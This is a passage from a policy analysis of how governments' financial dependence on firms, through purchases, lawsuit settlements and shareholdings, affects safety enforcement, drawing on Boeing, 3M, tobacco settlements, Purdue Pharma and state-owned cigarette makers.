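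The government's dependence on the firm explains well why debarment is weak, since the Air Force gave that reason itself. It is also a plausible motive for dropping the charge, but no documents support that. Waivers also weaken prosecutors' bargaining position, because a conviction frightens the company less if everyone expects a waiver. This is true even when prosecutors are willing to seek a conviction.

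### What happened to the planes

The dismissal did not end the FAA's restrictions. The aircraft are probably safer than they were in 2018, because regulators made Boeing redesign MCAS before the MAX could fly again. It is less clear what happened next, because the people responsible for catching bad work missed some of it.

The FAA stopped letting Boeing issue the final airworthiness certificates for new MAX planes in 2019 and for the larger 787 in 2022 (FAA 2026). The FAA itself must therefore have certified the Alaska Airlines plane, which left the factory in 2023 without the four bolts that should have held the panel. An inspector could not have seen that the bolts were missing by looking at the finished aircraft. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded in June 2025 that Boeing had failed to train and supervise its workers adequately. It also criticized the FAA because its surveillance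 had not dealt with repeated problems in how Boeing recorded the removal of parts. Neither failing involved a fighter contract, and taking over certification from Boeing had not been enough to prevent the accident.

After the accident, the FAA capped MAX production at 38 a month. The cap was still in force in September 2025 (Particle.news, *FAA Restores Limited Certification Authority to Boeing for Some 737 MAX*), and the agency raised it to 42 the following month. By June 2026, Boeing was building between 42 and 47 a month and aiming eventually for 63 (Corry, 2026, *Boeing moves to advance 737 MAX production rate*). Later that year, slow wing production was keeping Boeing from sustaining 47 a month (Airways, *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX*).

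The FAA returned the job of issuing the certificates to Boeing in stages. From September 29, 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued them in alternate weeks. Over eight months the agency found comparable production quality in both sets of planes, and on July 20, 2026 it gave the job back to Boeing entirely. This is a better comparison than most regulators manage, since the same factory built both sets of planes. But Boeing knew that the FAA was watching, and the Alaska case shows that a final inspection can miss a potentially lethal defect. The FAA says its inspectors can now spend more time on earlier stages of assembly, where someone might see a missing bolt. The change will look like a mistake if the agency withdraws them instead.

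The FAA approved two new Boeing models, the MAX 7 in August 2026 and the MAX 10 in October. According to FAA (2026), the agency itself did or directly reviewed much of the safety-critical work on the MAX 7, including the flight controls and the assessment of how pilots would respond. A law passed after the crashes required a modern cockpit alerting system on any airliner certified after December 2022. Boeing could not get the two models certified by then and said it might cancel the MAX 10, so Congress exempted both.

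In return, Congress required an extra source of data on the angle of the wing to the oncoming air, the measurement that had wrongly triggered MCAS, and a way for pilots to silence false stall warnings. Within three years of the MAX 10's approval, airlines must fit both to every MAX already flying. Ryan (2026) notes in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* that this approval has now triggered the fleet-wide requirements. The new models therefore lack one protection, while the whole fleet gains two others. Nobody has measured which arrangement would have saved more lives.

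### When the government approved the design

People hurt by a dangerous product can usually sue the maker, even if regulators do nothing. The Supreme Court limited that route for military equipment in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot, survived a crash into the sea off Virginia in 1983 but drowned in the cockpit. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outward, against the pressure of the water. The Court ruled by five votes to four that the maker of such equipment is not liable under state law for a design defect if it meets three conditions:

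1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

The reasoning resembles the enforcement condition. If juries could punish contractors for designs the military had chosen, the contractors would raise their prices and the government would end up paying. Justice Scalia, who wrote the opinion, added the third condition because a contractor protected from lawsuits would otherwise gain by keeping quiet about risks. The condition covers only what the supplier knows, though, so a company that avoids running a test has nothing to disclose. The stakes for soldiers are high because they generally cannot sue the government for injuries in service. If the contractor escapes as well, no court will compensate them. (Makers of the Covid-19 vaccines that the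 government bought have a separate and broader immunity by statute.)

### Earplugs and firefighting foam

The American military issued a double-ended earplug to its troops from about 2003 to 2015. One end was meant to block all noise, and the other to block gunfire but let speech through. Aearo Technologies, which 3M bought in 2008, had tested the plug in 2000 and found it too short to fit some ears properly. Aearo's laboratory stopped the first test of the noise-blocking end after eight of ten subjects because the results were poor, with a rating of about 11 decibels. Testers then folded back the flanges on the opposite end so that the plug went in deeper, which raised the rating to 22, and Aearo sold the plug with the higher figure.

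A competitor brought a whistleblower suit accusing 3M of hiding the defect from the military, and 3M settled it with the Justice Department in 2018 for $9.1 million without admitting liability. Veterans with hearing loss and tinnitus then sued, and the litigation became the largest of its kind in American history. 3M relied on *Boyle*, arguing that the Army had asked for a shorter plug and that an Army hearing specialist had known about the folding.

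Judge Casey Rodgers rejected the defense in July 2020, before any trial, because Aearo had designed the plug itself and the Army had bought a finished product without approving reasonably precise specifications for it. Juries then sided with the plaintiffs in ten of sixteen trials. Aearo filed for bankruptcy, but a judge dismissed the filing, and in August 2023 3M agreed to pay $6 billion. 3M was still appealing Rodgers's ruling at the time, so no higher court decided whether the defense applied.

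The Pentagon could have bought earplugs elsewhere, so D was close to zero, yet the government recovered less than a six-hundredth of what the veterans did. This suggests supply was not the obstacle. Officials may have given the harm little weight or known too little about it, while veterans who had lost their hearing had strong reason to pursue the company. The safeguard that worked in this case was a judge who held the supplier to the conditions of the legal defense.

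Firefighting foam is a harder case, because the military was much more involved in the design. In the 1960s, the Navy and 3M developed a foam that quickly smothers burning fuel, and a 1969 military specification required the fluorine-based chemicals that made it work. These chemicals are PFAS, which barely break down in nature. They have since spread from bases and airports into drinking water, and researchers have linked some of them to cancer. Water utilities and individuals sued the makers, who argued that they had only supplied what the Navy asked for.

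In September 2022 Judge Richard Gergel refused to rule for the makers on that question. The specification called for a class of chemicals without naming the ones 3M used, and a jury could conclude from the evidence that 3M had known more about the hazard than it told the government. Rather than let a jury decide, 3M agreed in June 2023 to pay water suppliers at least $10.3 billion.

The military still needed the foam. Ships and airfields had few substitutes that worked as fast, and a slower foam could also lead to deaths. When Congress told the Pentagon in 2019 to stop using the foam by October 2024, it allowed extensions of up to two years. The military's dependence delayed a safety measure, but the reason was public and the delay had a time limit.

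### Buying the safer product

Governments can use the same purchasing power to get safety features that a regulator has failed to impose. In 1981 the Reagan administration scrapped a rule that carmakers had fought for years, which would have required airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The Supreme Court overturned that decision in 1983. While the Transportation Department was writing a new rule, the General Services Administration, which buys the federal government's cars, ordered about 5,000 Ford Tempos with driver's airbags.

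The order gave Ford a guaranteed sale and put airbags in a fleet of ordinary cars, where people could see them work. Regulation, rather than the order, made airbags universal. The Transportation Department's 1984 rule, which insurers pressed for, introduced automatic protection from the 1987 model year, and in 1991 Congress required airbags in all new cars by the 1998 model year. The government's traffic safety agency estimates that frontal airbags had saved about 50,000 lives by 2017. The purchase accounts for a small share of those lives, though the share can't be measured. It probably helped mainly by weakening the argument that airbags were impractical. The government paid only slightly more per car for a few thousand cars.

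By early 2000, about 30 cities and counties were suing firearms makers, and the federal housing department was threatening to sue on behalf of public housing authorities. On March 17, 2000, Smith & Wesson, the country's best-known handgun maker, settled with the Clinton administration and some of the local governments. It promised to put locks on its guns, make triggers that small children could not pull, research guns that only their owner could fire, and sell only through dealers who followed a code of conduct. In exchange, the governments that signed agreed to drop the company from their lawsuits, and a coalition of mayors and other officials promised to favor its guns when buying for their police.

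The deal collapsed within about a year. Gun owners, encouraged by the National Rifle Association, boycotted the company, and Smith & Wesson closed factories for part of that summer. Many dealers dropped the brand because the code applied to every gun they sold, including other makers' guns. No other large manufacturer signed, so dealers could avoid the code by dropping Smith & Wesson. Police departments bought far fewer handguns than private citizens did, and many preferred other brands, so the promised orders could not make up for the lost sales. In May 2001 Smith & Wesson's British owner, which had paid $112 million for the company in 1987, sold it for $15 million.

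The threat of prosecution and lawsuits faded too. The Bush administration, which took office in January 2001, did not enforce the agreement, and in 2005 Congress barred most suits against gunmakers over crimes committed with their products. After the sale, Smith & Wesson put internal locks on its revolvers because its new owner made gun locks, but most of its other commitments lapsed.

The airbag order had required much less of Ford. No customer group punished Ford for selling the government a safer Tempo, and the later rules also applied to its competitors. Smith & Wesson accepted burdens that its rivals did not face. The officials it dealt with controlled only a small part of its market and could not bind their successors.

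## Settlements that pay the government from the firm's sales: tobacco

A government can come to depend on a firm without buying anything from it. If the government sues the firm and settles for payments that rise and fall with sales, any safety measure that cuts sales also cuts the government's income. This raises s, the government's share of the measure's cost. The largest such settlement is the one American states reached with the cigarette makers in 1998.

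### The Master Settlement Agreement

Mississippi sued the cigarette companies in 1994 to recover what it had spent on sick smokers through Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. More than 40 states eventually sued. Four of them, including Mississippi, settled separately in 1997 and 1998. In November 1998 the other 46 states, the District of Columbia and five territories signed the Master Settlement Agreement with Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds, Brown & Williamson and Lorillard, which together made nearly all the cigarettes sold in the country.

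The companies were to pay about $206 billion over the first 25 years and to keep paying after that. In return, the states dropped their lawsuits and gave up their claims, including future ones, over the health costs of smoking. The companies also agreed to stop advertising with cartoons, on billboards, and on buses and trains, and to stop putting brand names on clothing and other merchandise. They closed the Tobacco Institute, their lobbying group, and the Council for Tobacco Research, and promised not to oppose certain state laws, such as limits on vending machines and on candy cigarettes. They also paid for a new foundation, now called Truth Initiative, to discourage young people from smoking.

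### How a fall in sales cuts the payment

Each year's payment starts from a fixed national sum, which was $8 billion for 2004, and each state receives a fixed percentage. An independent auditor first adjusts the sum using formulas in the California Attorney General's copy of the *Master Settlement Agreement*. One adjustment raises it by inflation or 3 percent, whichever is higher. Another lowers it if the original companies ship fewer cigarettes than the 475.7 billion they shipped in 1997. The percentage cut is 98 percent of the percentage shortfall, so a 10 percent fall in shipments cuts the payment by 9.8 percent.

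Take a state that would receive $100 million with no adjustments.

| Shipments compared with 1997 | Inflation increase | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | none | $100.0 million |
| 90% | none | $90.2 million |
| 30% | none | $31.4 million |
| 30% | 144.4% | $76.7 million |

The 144.4 percent in the last row is the actual cumulative increase through 2025, according to *Calculation of Inflation Adjustment Under MSA Exhibit C* (2026), from the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG). Inflation was below 3 percent in 11 of the 14 years from 2012 to 2025, so the 3 percent minimum has raised the states' payments considerably and let them collect large sums from a shrinking market. At the shipment level in the last two rows, payments fall only when shipments drop by more than about 3 percent in a year.

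That is now happening. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *2026 Tobacco Master Settlement Agreement Forecast* (2026) projects that the state's payment will fall from $77.0 million in 2025 to $65.2 million in 2028. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, an advocacy group, counts $171.2 billion in payments across all signatories through 2025. This is about $35 billion less than the advertised total, and falling sales explain much of the gap.

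A third formula ties the states' payments to the companies' profits as well as their sales. If the companies' operating income from American cigarettes exceeds its 1996 level, adjusted for inflation, the states recover part of what they lost to falling volume, up to a quarter of the excess. Higher profit margins can therefore offset some of the states' losses when companies sell fewer cigarettes.

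The agreement also gives the states a reason to protect the companies that signed from those that did not. If the signers lose market share to outsiders, payments can fall, except in states that have passed and diligently enforce a law making outsiders put money in escrow for each cigarette they sell. Heidi Heitkamp, then North Dakota's attorney general, told the North Dakota Legislature (1999) that without the statute, "you could go down to zero". She also confirmed that the money would run out if virtually everyone quit smoking. NAAG's *Enforcing State Tobacco Laws* justifies the escrow laws as a way to stop manufacturers from selling at "artificially low prices" that ignore the health costs of smoking. States can seize the cigarettes of companies that do not comply. These laws shield Philip Morris and the other signers from cheap competitors, and they also reduce smoking by keeping cheap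 cigarettes off the market.

### Selling the future payments

Many states did not want to wait for their settlement payments. In 2002 Washington State sold 29.2 percent of its future payments to a public body, the Tobacco Settlement Authority. The authority raised the purchase price by issuing bonds, and the payments it had bought then went to the bondholders. Other states used tobacco bonds to cover budget deficits. In early 2003 Kansas was planning to sell $175 million of them, partly to cover a $105 million deficit.

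An outright sale lowers s, although critics often treat these bonds as the deepest form of dependence. If smoking falls faster than expected, the bondholders take the loss and the state keeps its cash. For this reason, the economists Jody Sindelar and Tracy Falba proposed such sales in *Health Affairs* in 2004 as a way to reduce the states' conflict of interest. A sale reduces the conflict less when the state keeps most of its payments, as Washington did, or when taxpayers back the bonds. New York's planned $4.2 billion offering in 2003 relied partly on income tax revenue. A state that expects to sell more bonds also needs investors to believe that the cigarette companies will go on paying.

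### The appeal bond

In March 2003 Judge Nicholas Byron, in Madison County, Illinois, ruled in *Price v. Philip Morris*, a class action on behalf of Illinois smokers, that the company had misled smokers about the safety of "light" cigarettes. He ordered it to pay $10.1 billion. A losing defendant that wants to appeal usually has to post a bond guaranteeing payment if the appeal fails. Byron set the bond at $12 billion.

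Philip Morris owed the states $2.6 billion on April 15. It wrote to the attorneys general that it was "presently uncertain" whether it would pay, according to the Washington Attorney General (2003). The threat immediately affected the bond market. Underwriters refused to close a bond sale meant to help tobacco-growing regions, and the dispute put California's planned $2 billion sale in doubt, according to *State Tobacco Dependence*, a press article reposted by Reclaim Democracy.

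Thirty-seven attorneys general then filed a brief asking Byron to set a bond that would not disrupt the payments. Most of their states had sued Philip Morris a few years earlier. Drew Edmondson of Oklahoma, the president of their association, said many states had already written the money into their budgets, according to the Southeast Missourian's *Judge asked to lower tobacco bond in Illinois lawsuit*. On April 14 Byron cut the bond to $6.8 billion, and Philip Morris announced it would pay the states on time. He restored the $12 billion bond that summer after an appeals court ruled that he had to, but in September the Illinois Supreme Court reduced it to a $6 billion note and $800 million in deposits. The same court threw out the verdict in 2005, ruling that federal regulators had authorized the "light" label.

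The episode is the clearest evidence that settlement money changed what state officials did. They sided with a company against its customers in another state's court and gave their budgets as a reason. But they did not defend the company's conduct or ask Byron to change the verdict. Their brief asked for a bond large enough to protect Illinois consumers, and the attorneys general had warned Philip Morris that they would sue if it missed the payment.

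Not all the states with the most money at stake joined in. The Los Angeles Times' *37 Attorneys General Back Philip Morris* reported that California stood to lose $330.7 million, more than any other state, but neither California nor New York signed. A smaller bond put the plaintiffs at risk, because Philip Morris might be unable to pay them after a failed appeal. It posed little danger to smokers' health, since a bankrupt Philip Morris would probably have kept making cigarettes under court supervision.

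FindLaw's *Money for Nothing* describes how Florida's legislature helped the tobacco industry when a class action there threatened an award too large for any company to post the bond needed to appeal. A law passed in 2000 capped the bond for punitive damages at $100 million, and the jury went on to award $145 billion. Florida received hundreds of millions of dollars a year from its own settlement with the same companies.

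### How much went to prevention

The states had sued in the name of public health, but the agreement let them spend the money on anything. The National Conference of State Legislatures found that only 4 percent of fiscal 2003 payments went to tobacco prevention. Just after the appeal-bond dispute, the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids cited that figure in *Real Issue in Illinois Case is…* and accused the attorneys general of invoking prevention to defend the settlement while their states ignored it in their budgets.

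States still spend little of their tobacco money on prevention. In fiscal 2026 they will spend $728.6 million on prevention and on helping people quit, which is 22 percent of the level that the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommends. That is 3.4 percent of what they collect from tobacco taxes and settlement payments combined, according to Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Broken Promises to Our Children*, and about a tenth of the settlement payments alone. Only Maine meets the CDC's recommendation. Tobacco companies spend nearly 12 times as much on marketing as the states spend on prevention.

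### What happened to smoking

Smoking fell sharply while the states were getting used to the settlement money. About 24 percent of American adults smoked in 1998, and just under 10 percent do now. In the CDC's national survey, the share of high school students who had smoked in the past month fell from 36 percent in 1997 to about 4 percent in 2021.

Part of this decline came from the settlement. On the day the states signed, the companies raised their wholesale price by 45 cents a pack to cover the payments. Smokers therefore paid for the settlement, which worked much like a national cigarette tax. A pack cost about $2.20 at the time, so the price rose by about a fifth. Economists commonly estimate that a 10 percent price rise cuts cigarette consumption by about 4 percent, which implies a drop of about 8 percent. Americans smoked about 465 billion cigarettes in 1998 and 435 billion in 1999,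 a drop of 6 or 7 percent.

The economist David Cutler and colleagues estimated the settlement's effects in Massachusetts in a 2002 article. They valued the health benefits through 2025, mostly from longer lives, at $65 billion in 1999 dollars, about ten times the value of any other effect, including the payments themselves. They did not subtract the pleasure that smokers gave up, and said that the net benefit depends mainly on how one values that pleasure. Frank Sloan and Justin Trogdon (2004) compared age groups nationally and found that the price rise lowered smoking rates most among the youngest and oldest adults, by about 13 percent by 2002.

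The foundation that the settlement created also helped reduce youth smoking. Matthew Farrelly and colleagues (2005) compared places where its "truth" advertisements ran more and less heavily, and attributed about 22 percent of the decline between 1999 and 2002 to the campaign.

The settlement does not explain all of the decline in smoking. Adult smoking was already down from more than 40 percent in the 1960s and would have kept falling. The reversal in youth smoking is more striking because the rate had been rising for most of the 1990s, but it peaked in 1997, before the agreement. The federal government raised its cigarette tax by 62 cents in 2009, states raised theirs, and many banned smoking in bars and restaurants. In the 2010s e-cigarettes replaced cigarettes for many teenagers. More than 1.6 million young Americans now use e-cigarettes, compared with 2.25 million who use any tobacco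 product. Because the agreement raised prices in every state at once, there are also no unaffected states to use as a comparison.

### Whether dependence weakened state policy

The payments could have done harm even if smoking declined, because it might have fallen further if states had done more. The CDC shortfall suggests that they could have, but there are two reasons to doubt that the payments held them back.

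One is that a single state barely affects its own payment. The auditor counts cigarettes shipped nationwide, and each state's percentage is fixed. Suppose the states share $6 billion, and one of them receives 2 percent of it, or $120 million, and also has 2 percent of the country's smokers. If it cuts its own smoking by 10 percent, national shipments fall by 0.2 percent, and it loses less than $250,000. The other states bear the rest of the loss. Its own cigarette tax is a far larger concern. If that tax brings in $200 million, the same fall in smoking costs $20 million. (A government that owns its cigarette company outright has more to lose still.)

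The states also tightened tobacco policy. Their average cigarette tax rose from about 43 cents a pack in 2002 to more than $1.90. A tax increase can raise revenue even though people smoke less, so it suits a state that needs the money. Many states banned indoor smoking too, although these bans bring in no revenue.

States have done least on measures that cost money or cut sales without raising revenue. The American Lung Association (2026) gave failing grades to 40 states on prevention funding and 46 on ending the sale of flavored tobacco. Dependence on tobacco revenue would produce this pattern, but so would ordinary budget pressure and industry lobbying, and states also neglected prevention before 1998. Cary Gross and colleagues (2002) found that tobacco-growing states devoted less of their settlement money to prevention, which suggests that farm and industry politics played a role. None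 of this research isolates the effect of the bonds or the payments on state laws.

The settlement mattered more in an emergency. A state can discourage smoking and lose almost none of its payments, but a Philip Morris bankruptcy would have cut off every state's money at once. The states therefore had little to lose from their own health policies (a small s) but a lot to lose from anything that might bankrupt the firm and stop its payments (a large D). This fits what they did in 2003 better than the idea that they wanted people to keep smoking.

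### Philip Morris and the Food and Drug Administration

When the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried to regulate cigarettes in 1996, the industry sued, and in 2000 the Supreme Court ruled five to four that Congress had not given the agency that power. Philip Morris then began to support a law granting it. Patricia McDaniel and Ruth Malone (2005), who read the company's internal documents, concluded that it wanted to look legitimate and responsible and to improve its position in lawsuits.

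Congress passed the law in 2009. Some of Philip Morris's rivals opposed it, and critics called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", because limits on advertising and new products help the company that already has the most customers, and Philip Morris had about half the market. The law forbids the FDA to ban cigarettes or require that they contain no nicotine. But it ended the use of words like "light", the subject of the *Price* case, banned most cigarette flavors, and made companies get permission before selling new products. The flavor ban left out menthol, which accounts for more than a third of American cigarette sales. The FDA proposed a menthol ban in 2022, and the government withdrew the proposal in January 2025.

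Smoking continued to decline after 2009, but that year's federal tax increase and the spread of e-cigarettes make the FDA's contribution hard to measure. The law avoids one defect of the 1998 settlement, because the FDA's tobacco budget does not shrink when people stop smoking. Tobacco companies pay for that budget, but Congress sets the total, now $712 million a year, and divides it among them by market share.

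### The European Union and smuggled cigarettes

Smuggling harms health because it supplies cheap, untaxed cigarettes to people who would quit if they had to pay the tax. In *Approaches for Controlling Illicit Tobacco Trade*, Ross, Husain and colleagues (2015) estimate that 11.6 percent of the world cigarette market is illicit. Manufacturers can profit from smuggling because they are paid when they sell to a trader, whatever the trader does next.

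In November 2000 the European Union sued Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds and Japan Tobacco in New York, accusing them of running a worldwide smuggling scheme. Ten member states joined the case. In January 2004 an American appeals court ruled against the EU on its smuggling claims, largely because American courts do not collect other countries' taxes. That July the EU and the ten states dropped their case against Philip Morris in exchange for $1 billion over 12 years and $250 million for legal fees. *Assessment of the European Union's illicit trade agreements* (Joossens, Gilmore and colleagues, 2015) describes similar agreements that three more companies signed.

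| Company | Signed | Annual payments, total | Runs until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philip Morris | 2004 | $1 billion | 2016 |
| Japan Tobacco International | 2007 | $400 million | 2022 |
| British American Tobacco | 2010 | $200 million | 2030 |
| Imperial Tobacco | 2010 | $300 million | 2030 |

These sums are fixed, so European governments receive the same amount even if people smoke less. A separate penalty was meant to change the companies' behavior. When customs officers seized more than 50,000 of a company's genuine cigarettes, the company had to pay the full tax that the smugglers had evaded. Once seizures of its cigarettes passed an annual threshold, originally 90 million for Philip Morris, the payment rose to five times the tax.

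Joossens and colleagues found that the companies rarely paid much. The seizure payments totaled €70.7 million from 2006 to 2012, while the EU's anti-fraud office estimated that illicit cigarettes cost governments about €10 billion a year in tax. Joossens and colleagues calculated that the payments recovered 0.08 percent of the loss. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the €10 billion includes tax lost on brands that none of the four companies made. Even so, the 2012 payments covered only about 20 million of the 3.8 billion cigarettes seized in the EU that year.

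Smugglers had switched to smaller loads, which fell below the threshold for payment. In Poland, which seized more cigarettes than any other member state, the average seizure in 2011 was about 5,200 cigarettes. The companies also owed nothing for counterfeits, and customs officials relied on the companies to identify them. By October 2013 the manufacturers had classified 78 percent of the cigarettes in qualifying seizures as fake. The agreements let officials call in an independent laboratory if they disagreed, but no such laboratory had ever checked. Philip Morris International classified 92 percent of the seized cigarettes carrying its brands in 2011 as counterfeit, while a study it had commissioned put the figure at 16 percent among its illicit cigarettes that Europeans smoked. Joossens and colleagues concede that large shipments may contain a higher share of fakes. In 2011 officials also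 raised Philip Morris's threshold for the fivefold penalty from 90 million cigarettes to 450 million.

The companies presented the agreements as proof that they could be partners against organized crime. The European Commission defended the first agreement in a 2016 assessment, which reported that seizures of genuine Philip Morris cigarettes had fallen by about 85 percent between 2006 and 2014. It added that the illicit market as a whole had not shrunk, because smugglers had moved to other brands. The drop in seizures may reflect a real improvement, since the agreement required stricter control of wholesalers. But the figure also depends on the company's own decisions about which cigarettes were genuine, so it cannot settle the question that Joossens and colleagues raised.

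They also feared that years of meetings would make the companies acceptable partners on health policy generally. The Commission's top lawyer when it negotiated the first two agreements later joined a law firm that worked for Philip Morris International. Yet in 2014, with all four agreements in force, the EU adopted a much stricter tobacco law that required large picture warnings, banned menthol cigarettes from a later date and created the EU's own system for tracking packs. Philip Morris International challenged the law in court and lost. The partnership on smuggling did not prevent the law, though it may have softened it.

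The European Parliament voted against renewing the Philip Morris agreement in March 2016, and the Commission let it expire that July, citing the changed market and the new tracking system. The EU had kept suing R.J. Reynolds instead of settling, and it collected nothing from that company because the US Supreme Court ruled against it in June 2016. By comparison, the money from Philip Morris was a good result for a weak lawsuit, but enforcing the agreement depended on evidence that Philip Morris controlled.

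### Purdue's successor company

Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid painkiller OxyContin, filed for bankruptcy in 2019 while facing thousands of lawsuits over addiction and overdose deaths. In 2020 the Justice Department was reportedly preparing to require Purdue to continue as a public benefit company, selling OxyContin on behalf of the states and cities suing it. Twenty-five attorneys general objected in a letter published by the Massachusetts Attorney General (2020). They wanted the business to have private owners so that governments could enforce the law against it "with the same impartiality as for any other company". Members of Congress made the same point in a letter from the Office of Rep. Katherine Clark (2020).

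The final arrangement meets that objection only partly. On May 1, 2026, Purdue's operations passed to a new company, Knoa Pharma, which belongs to a nonprofit foundation, not a government. But Knoa still sells opioids. Its earnings after expenses will go to the foundation and to state and local governments to pay for addiction treatment and prevention, according to the New York Attorney General's *Attorney General James Secures Approval of Purdue Bankruptcy Plan* (2025). Letitia James, who announced the plan, had signed the 2020 letter.

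The states have a much smaller financial stake in Knoa's sales than they had in Philip Morris's. Most of the $7.4 billion settlement is fixed payments from the Sackler family, Purdue's former owners. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday* (2026) lists $1.5 billion from the family at the start and a further $1.4 billion by 2029, along with about $900 million from Purdue. Knoa may not market opioids, lobby, or pay its staff according to opioid sales, and an independent monitor checks that it complies, whereas the cigarette companies kept the right to advertise and to seek higher sales.

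Knoa has operated for only seven months, which is too short to judge its safety record. National overdose deaths will remain a poor measure of that record, because illicitly made fentanyl causes most of them. The monitor's findings on how many of Knoa's pills reach the black market would be more useful, particularly if the monitor publishes them.

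## Equity: when the government owns part of the firm

The attorneys general who objected to a publicly run Purdue in 2020 assumed that governments go easier on companies they own. There is some evidence on whether they do, because governments have owned cigarette makers, power plants, waterworks and, for four years, much of General Motors.

### What a stake changes

Shares entitle their owner to part of the profits and usually to votes. A large holding or a special agreement can add a seat on the board or a veto. A government that buys shares also ties its reputation to the company, because voters will see the company's successes and accidents as partly the government's own.

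The money matters less than one might expect, because the state already taxes every company's profit. Suppose a safety measure costs an American firm $100 million in profit. The federal tax on profits is 21 percent, so the Treasury loses $21 million without owning a single share, and the shareholders lose the other $79 million. If the government holds 5 percent of the shares, the size of the stake that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has proposed, it loses a further $3.95 million. Its share of the cost, s, rises from 21 percent to about 25 percent. In general,

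s = t + (1 − t)e

where t is the tax rate and e is the fraction of the firm that the state owns. The table applies this to the earlier example, in which the measure costs the firm 200, officials weigh the harm at 50, and the state does not depend on the firm's supply.

| State's stake | s | Cost to the state | Does the state act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.0% | 42.0 | Yes |
| 5% | 25.0% | 49.9 | Yes, barely |
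| 10% | 28.9% | 57.8 | No |
| One third | 47.3% | 94.7 | No |
| 60% | 68.4% | 136.8 | No |

A 5 percent stake would therefore reverse only decisions that were already very close. The federal corporate tax rate was 35 percent until 2018, and the government would now have to own about 18 percent of a company to have as large an interest in its profits as it then had through tax alone. Few people expected the tax cut, which reduced that interest, to make safety inspectors stricter. The arithmetic is different for a company that pays no tax because it is losing money or has old losses to deduct, since the stake may be the government's only interest in its profits.

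Ownership can still matter for reasons the formula leaves out. Tax revenue goes into the general budget, and no official has to answer for the part that came from one firm. Shares usually belong to a particular ministry or fund, whose staff have to explain a loss. If the company is listed, its share price is also public, so a minister can boast about a gain and may have to account for a fall the day after a recall. This could make officials reluctant to order the recall. But the government will also take more of the blame if the product kills people, which raises w, the weight officials give to the harm.

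Votes and board seats give a government information that could help it regulate, but a director also owes a duty to the company. Bangladesh's government owns part of British American Tobacco's local company, and senior civil servants from the industry and agriculture ministries have sat on its board. *'A contradiction between our state and the tobacco company'*, an interview study, quotes a think-tank employee as saying that a director becomes responsible for developing the company. Other interviewees pointed to a former director who went on to chair the national tax authority, and suspected that such ties explained the industry's favorable taxes. The interviews record what informed people believed, which is weaker evidence than proof that officials changed a tax decision.

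### Governments that sell cigarettes

Tobacco is the best industry for studying the effects of government ownership, because the product is so harmful and so many governments sell it. The Examination's *When governments own tobacco companies, who watches out for your health?* (2025) counts 17 countries, plus Taiwan, with stakes in tobacco companies that together make more than half of the world's cigarettes.

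Under the law that set up Japan Tobacco, the Japanese government must always own at least a third of the issued shares, and the finance minister must approve the appointment of directors, mergers and changes to the company's articles, according to Japan Tobacco's *Regulations and Key Laws* (2026). The minister held 666.9 million shares at the end of 2025, or 33.34 percent of the two billion issued, according to Japan Tobacco's *Integrated Report 2026* (2026), so the government has sold nearly everything the law lets it sell. Critics usually cite a higher figure, 37.56 percent, which leaves out the shares that the company has bought back.

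The finance ministry also approves the retail price of cigarettes and decides on tobacco tax increases. The *Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index 2025* (Assunta, 2025) ranks Japan among the countries where the industry influences policy most. Japan has no ban on tobacco advertising and requires no picture warnings on packs. Its 2018 indoor smoking law exempts small existing restaurants and bars, which make up more than half of all restaurants and bars, according to the index's entry on Japan.

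Yet the United States, Switzerland and the Dominican Republic rank even lower than Japan, and none of them is on The Examination's list of owners. Japan has both weak rules and a state shareholder, but weak rules are also common where private companies lobby hard. Even with both, smoking in Japan has fallen steeply, from about 28 percent of adults in 2003 to about 16 percent in 2023, though many of the remaining smokers have switched to heated tobacco.

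In China the owner and the regulator are hardly separate. China National Tobacco Corporation makes nearly half of the world's cigarettes, and the State Tobacco Monopoly Administration oversees it. Tobacco Tactics' *China National Tobacco Corporation* describes the two as essentially one organization, which is also responsible for tobacco control. The state collects both the tax and the profit, so s is 100 percent. The Examination reports that the government has routinely included company employees in its delegations to meetings on the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, and let the company weaken the treaty's Chinese translation. China promised a national ban on indoor smoking when it joined the treaty, but The Examination found that it has never passed one and that the monopoly has fought cities' attempts to introduce their own. China's cigarette consumption rose 39 percent between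 2003 and 2023, while sales in the rest of the world fell 26.4 percent, according to NDTV. Chinese incomes also grew several times over in those years, which made cigarettes more affordable and would have raised sales under any owner.

Thailand has a state cigarette company too, and some of Asia's strictest tobacco rules, including high taxes, graphic warnings and plain packs. The Examination reports that the company's sales fell by half between 2013 and 2022. Smoking fell much less, from about 21 percent of adults in 2014 to 17 percent in 2021. The company's sales fell more than smoking did partly because Philip Morris cut prices after a 2017 tax change and took some of its customers. The government evidently let its own company lose business. Officials have sat on the company's board, as in China, but unlike China's monopoly, the company has no place on the committee that sets tobacco policy.

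In *State-ownership of tobacco industry*, Hogg, Hill and Collin (2016) use China and Thailand to distinguish three views of government ownership of cigarette companies. The first is that ownership creates a conflict of interest that nothing can cure. The second is that the conflict is real but institutions can make it better or worse, as the two countries suggest. The third is that a state could order its company to sell less. Hogg and colleagues favor legally separating the officials who oversee the company from those responsible for tobacco control over selling the company.

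A government that owns the seller can close shops, end promotions and raise prices without fighting the seller first. Finland, Iceland, Norway and Sweden do this with alcohol through state shops that limit outlets and opening hours, and their alcohol consumption is well below the European Union average. *A Public Health Framework for Legalized Retail Marijuana* proposes similar monopolies for cannabis, but warns that states often put revenue ahead of health unless specific policies make health the priority. No country has yet run a tobacco monopoly in order to shrink it.

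### What happened when states brought in private owners

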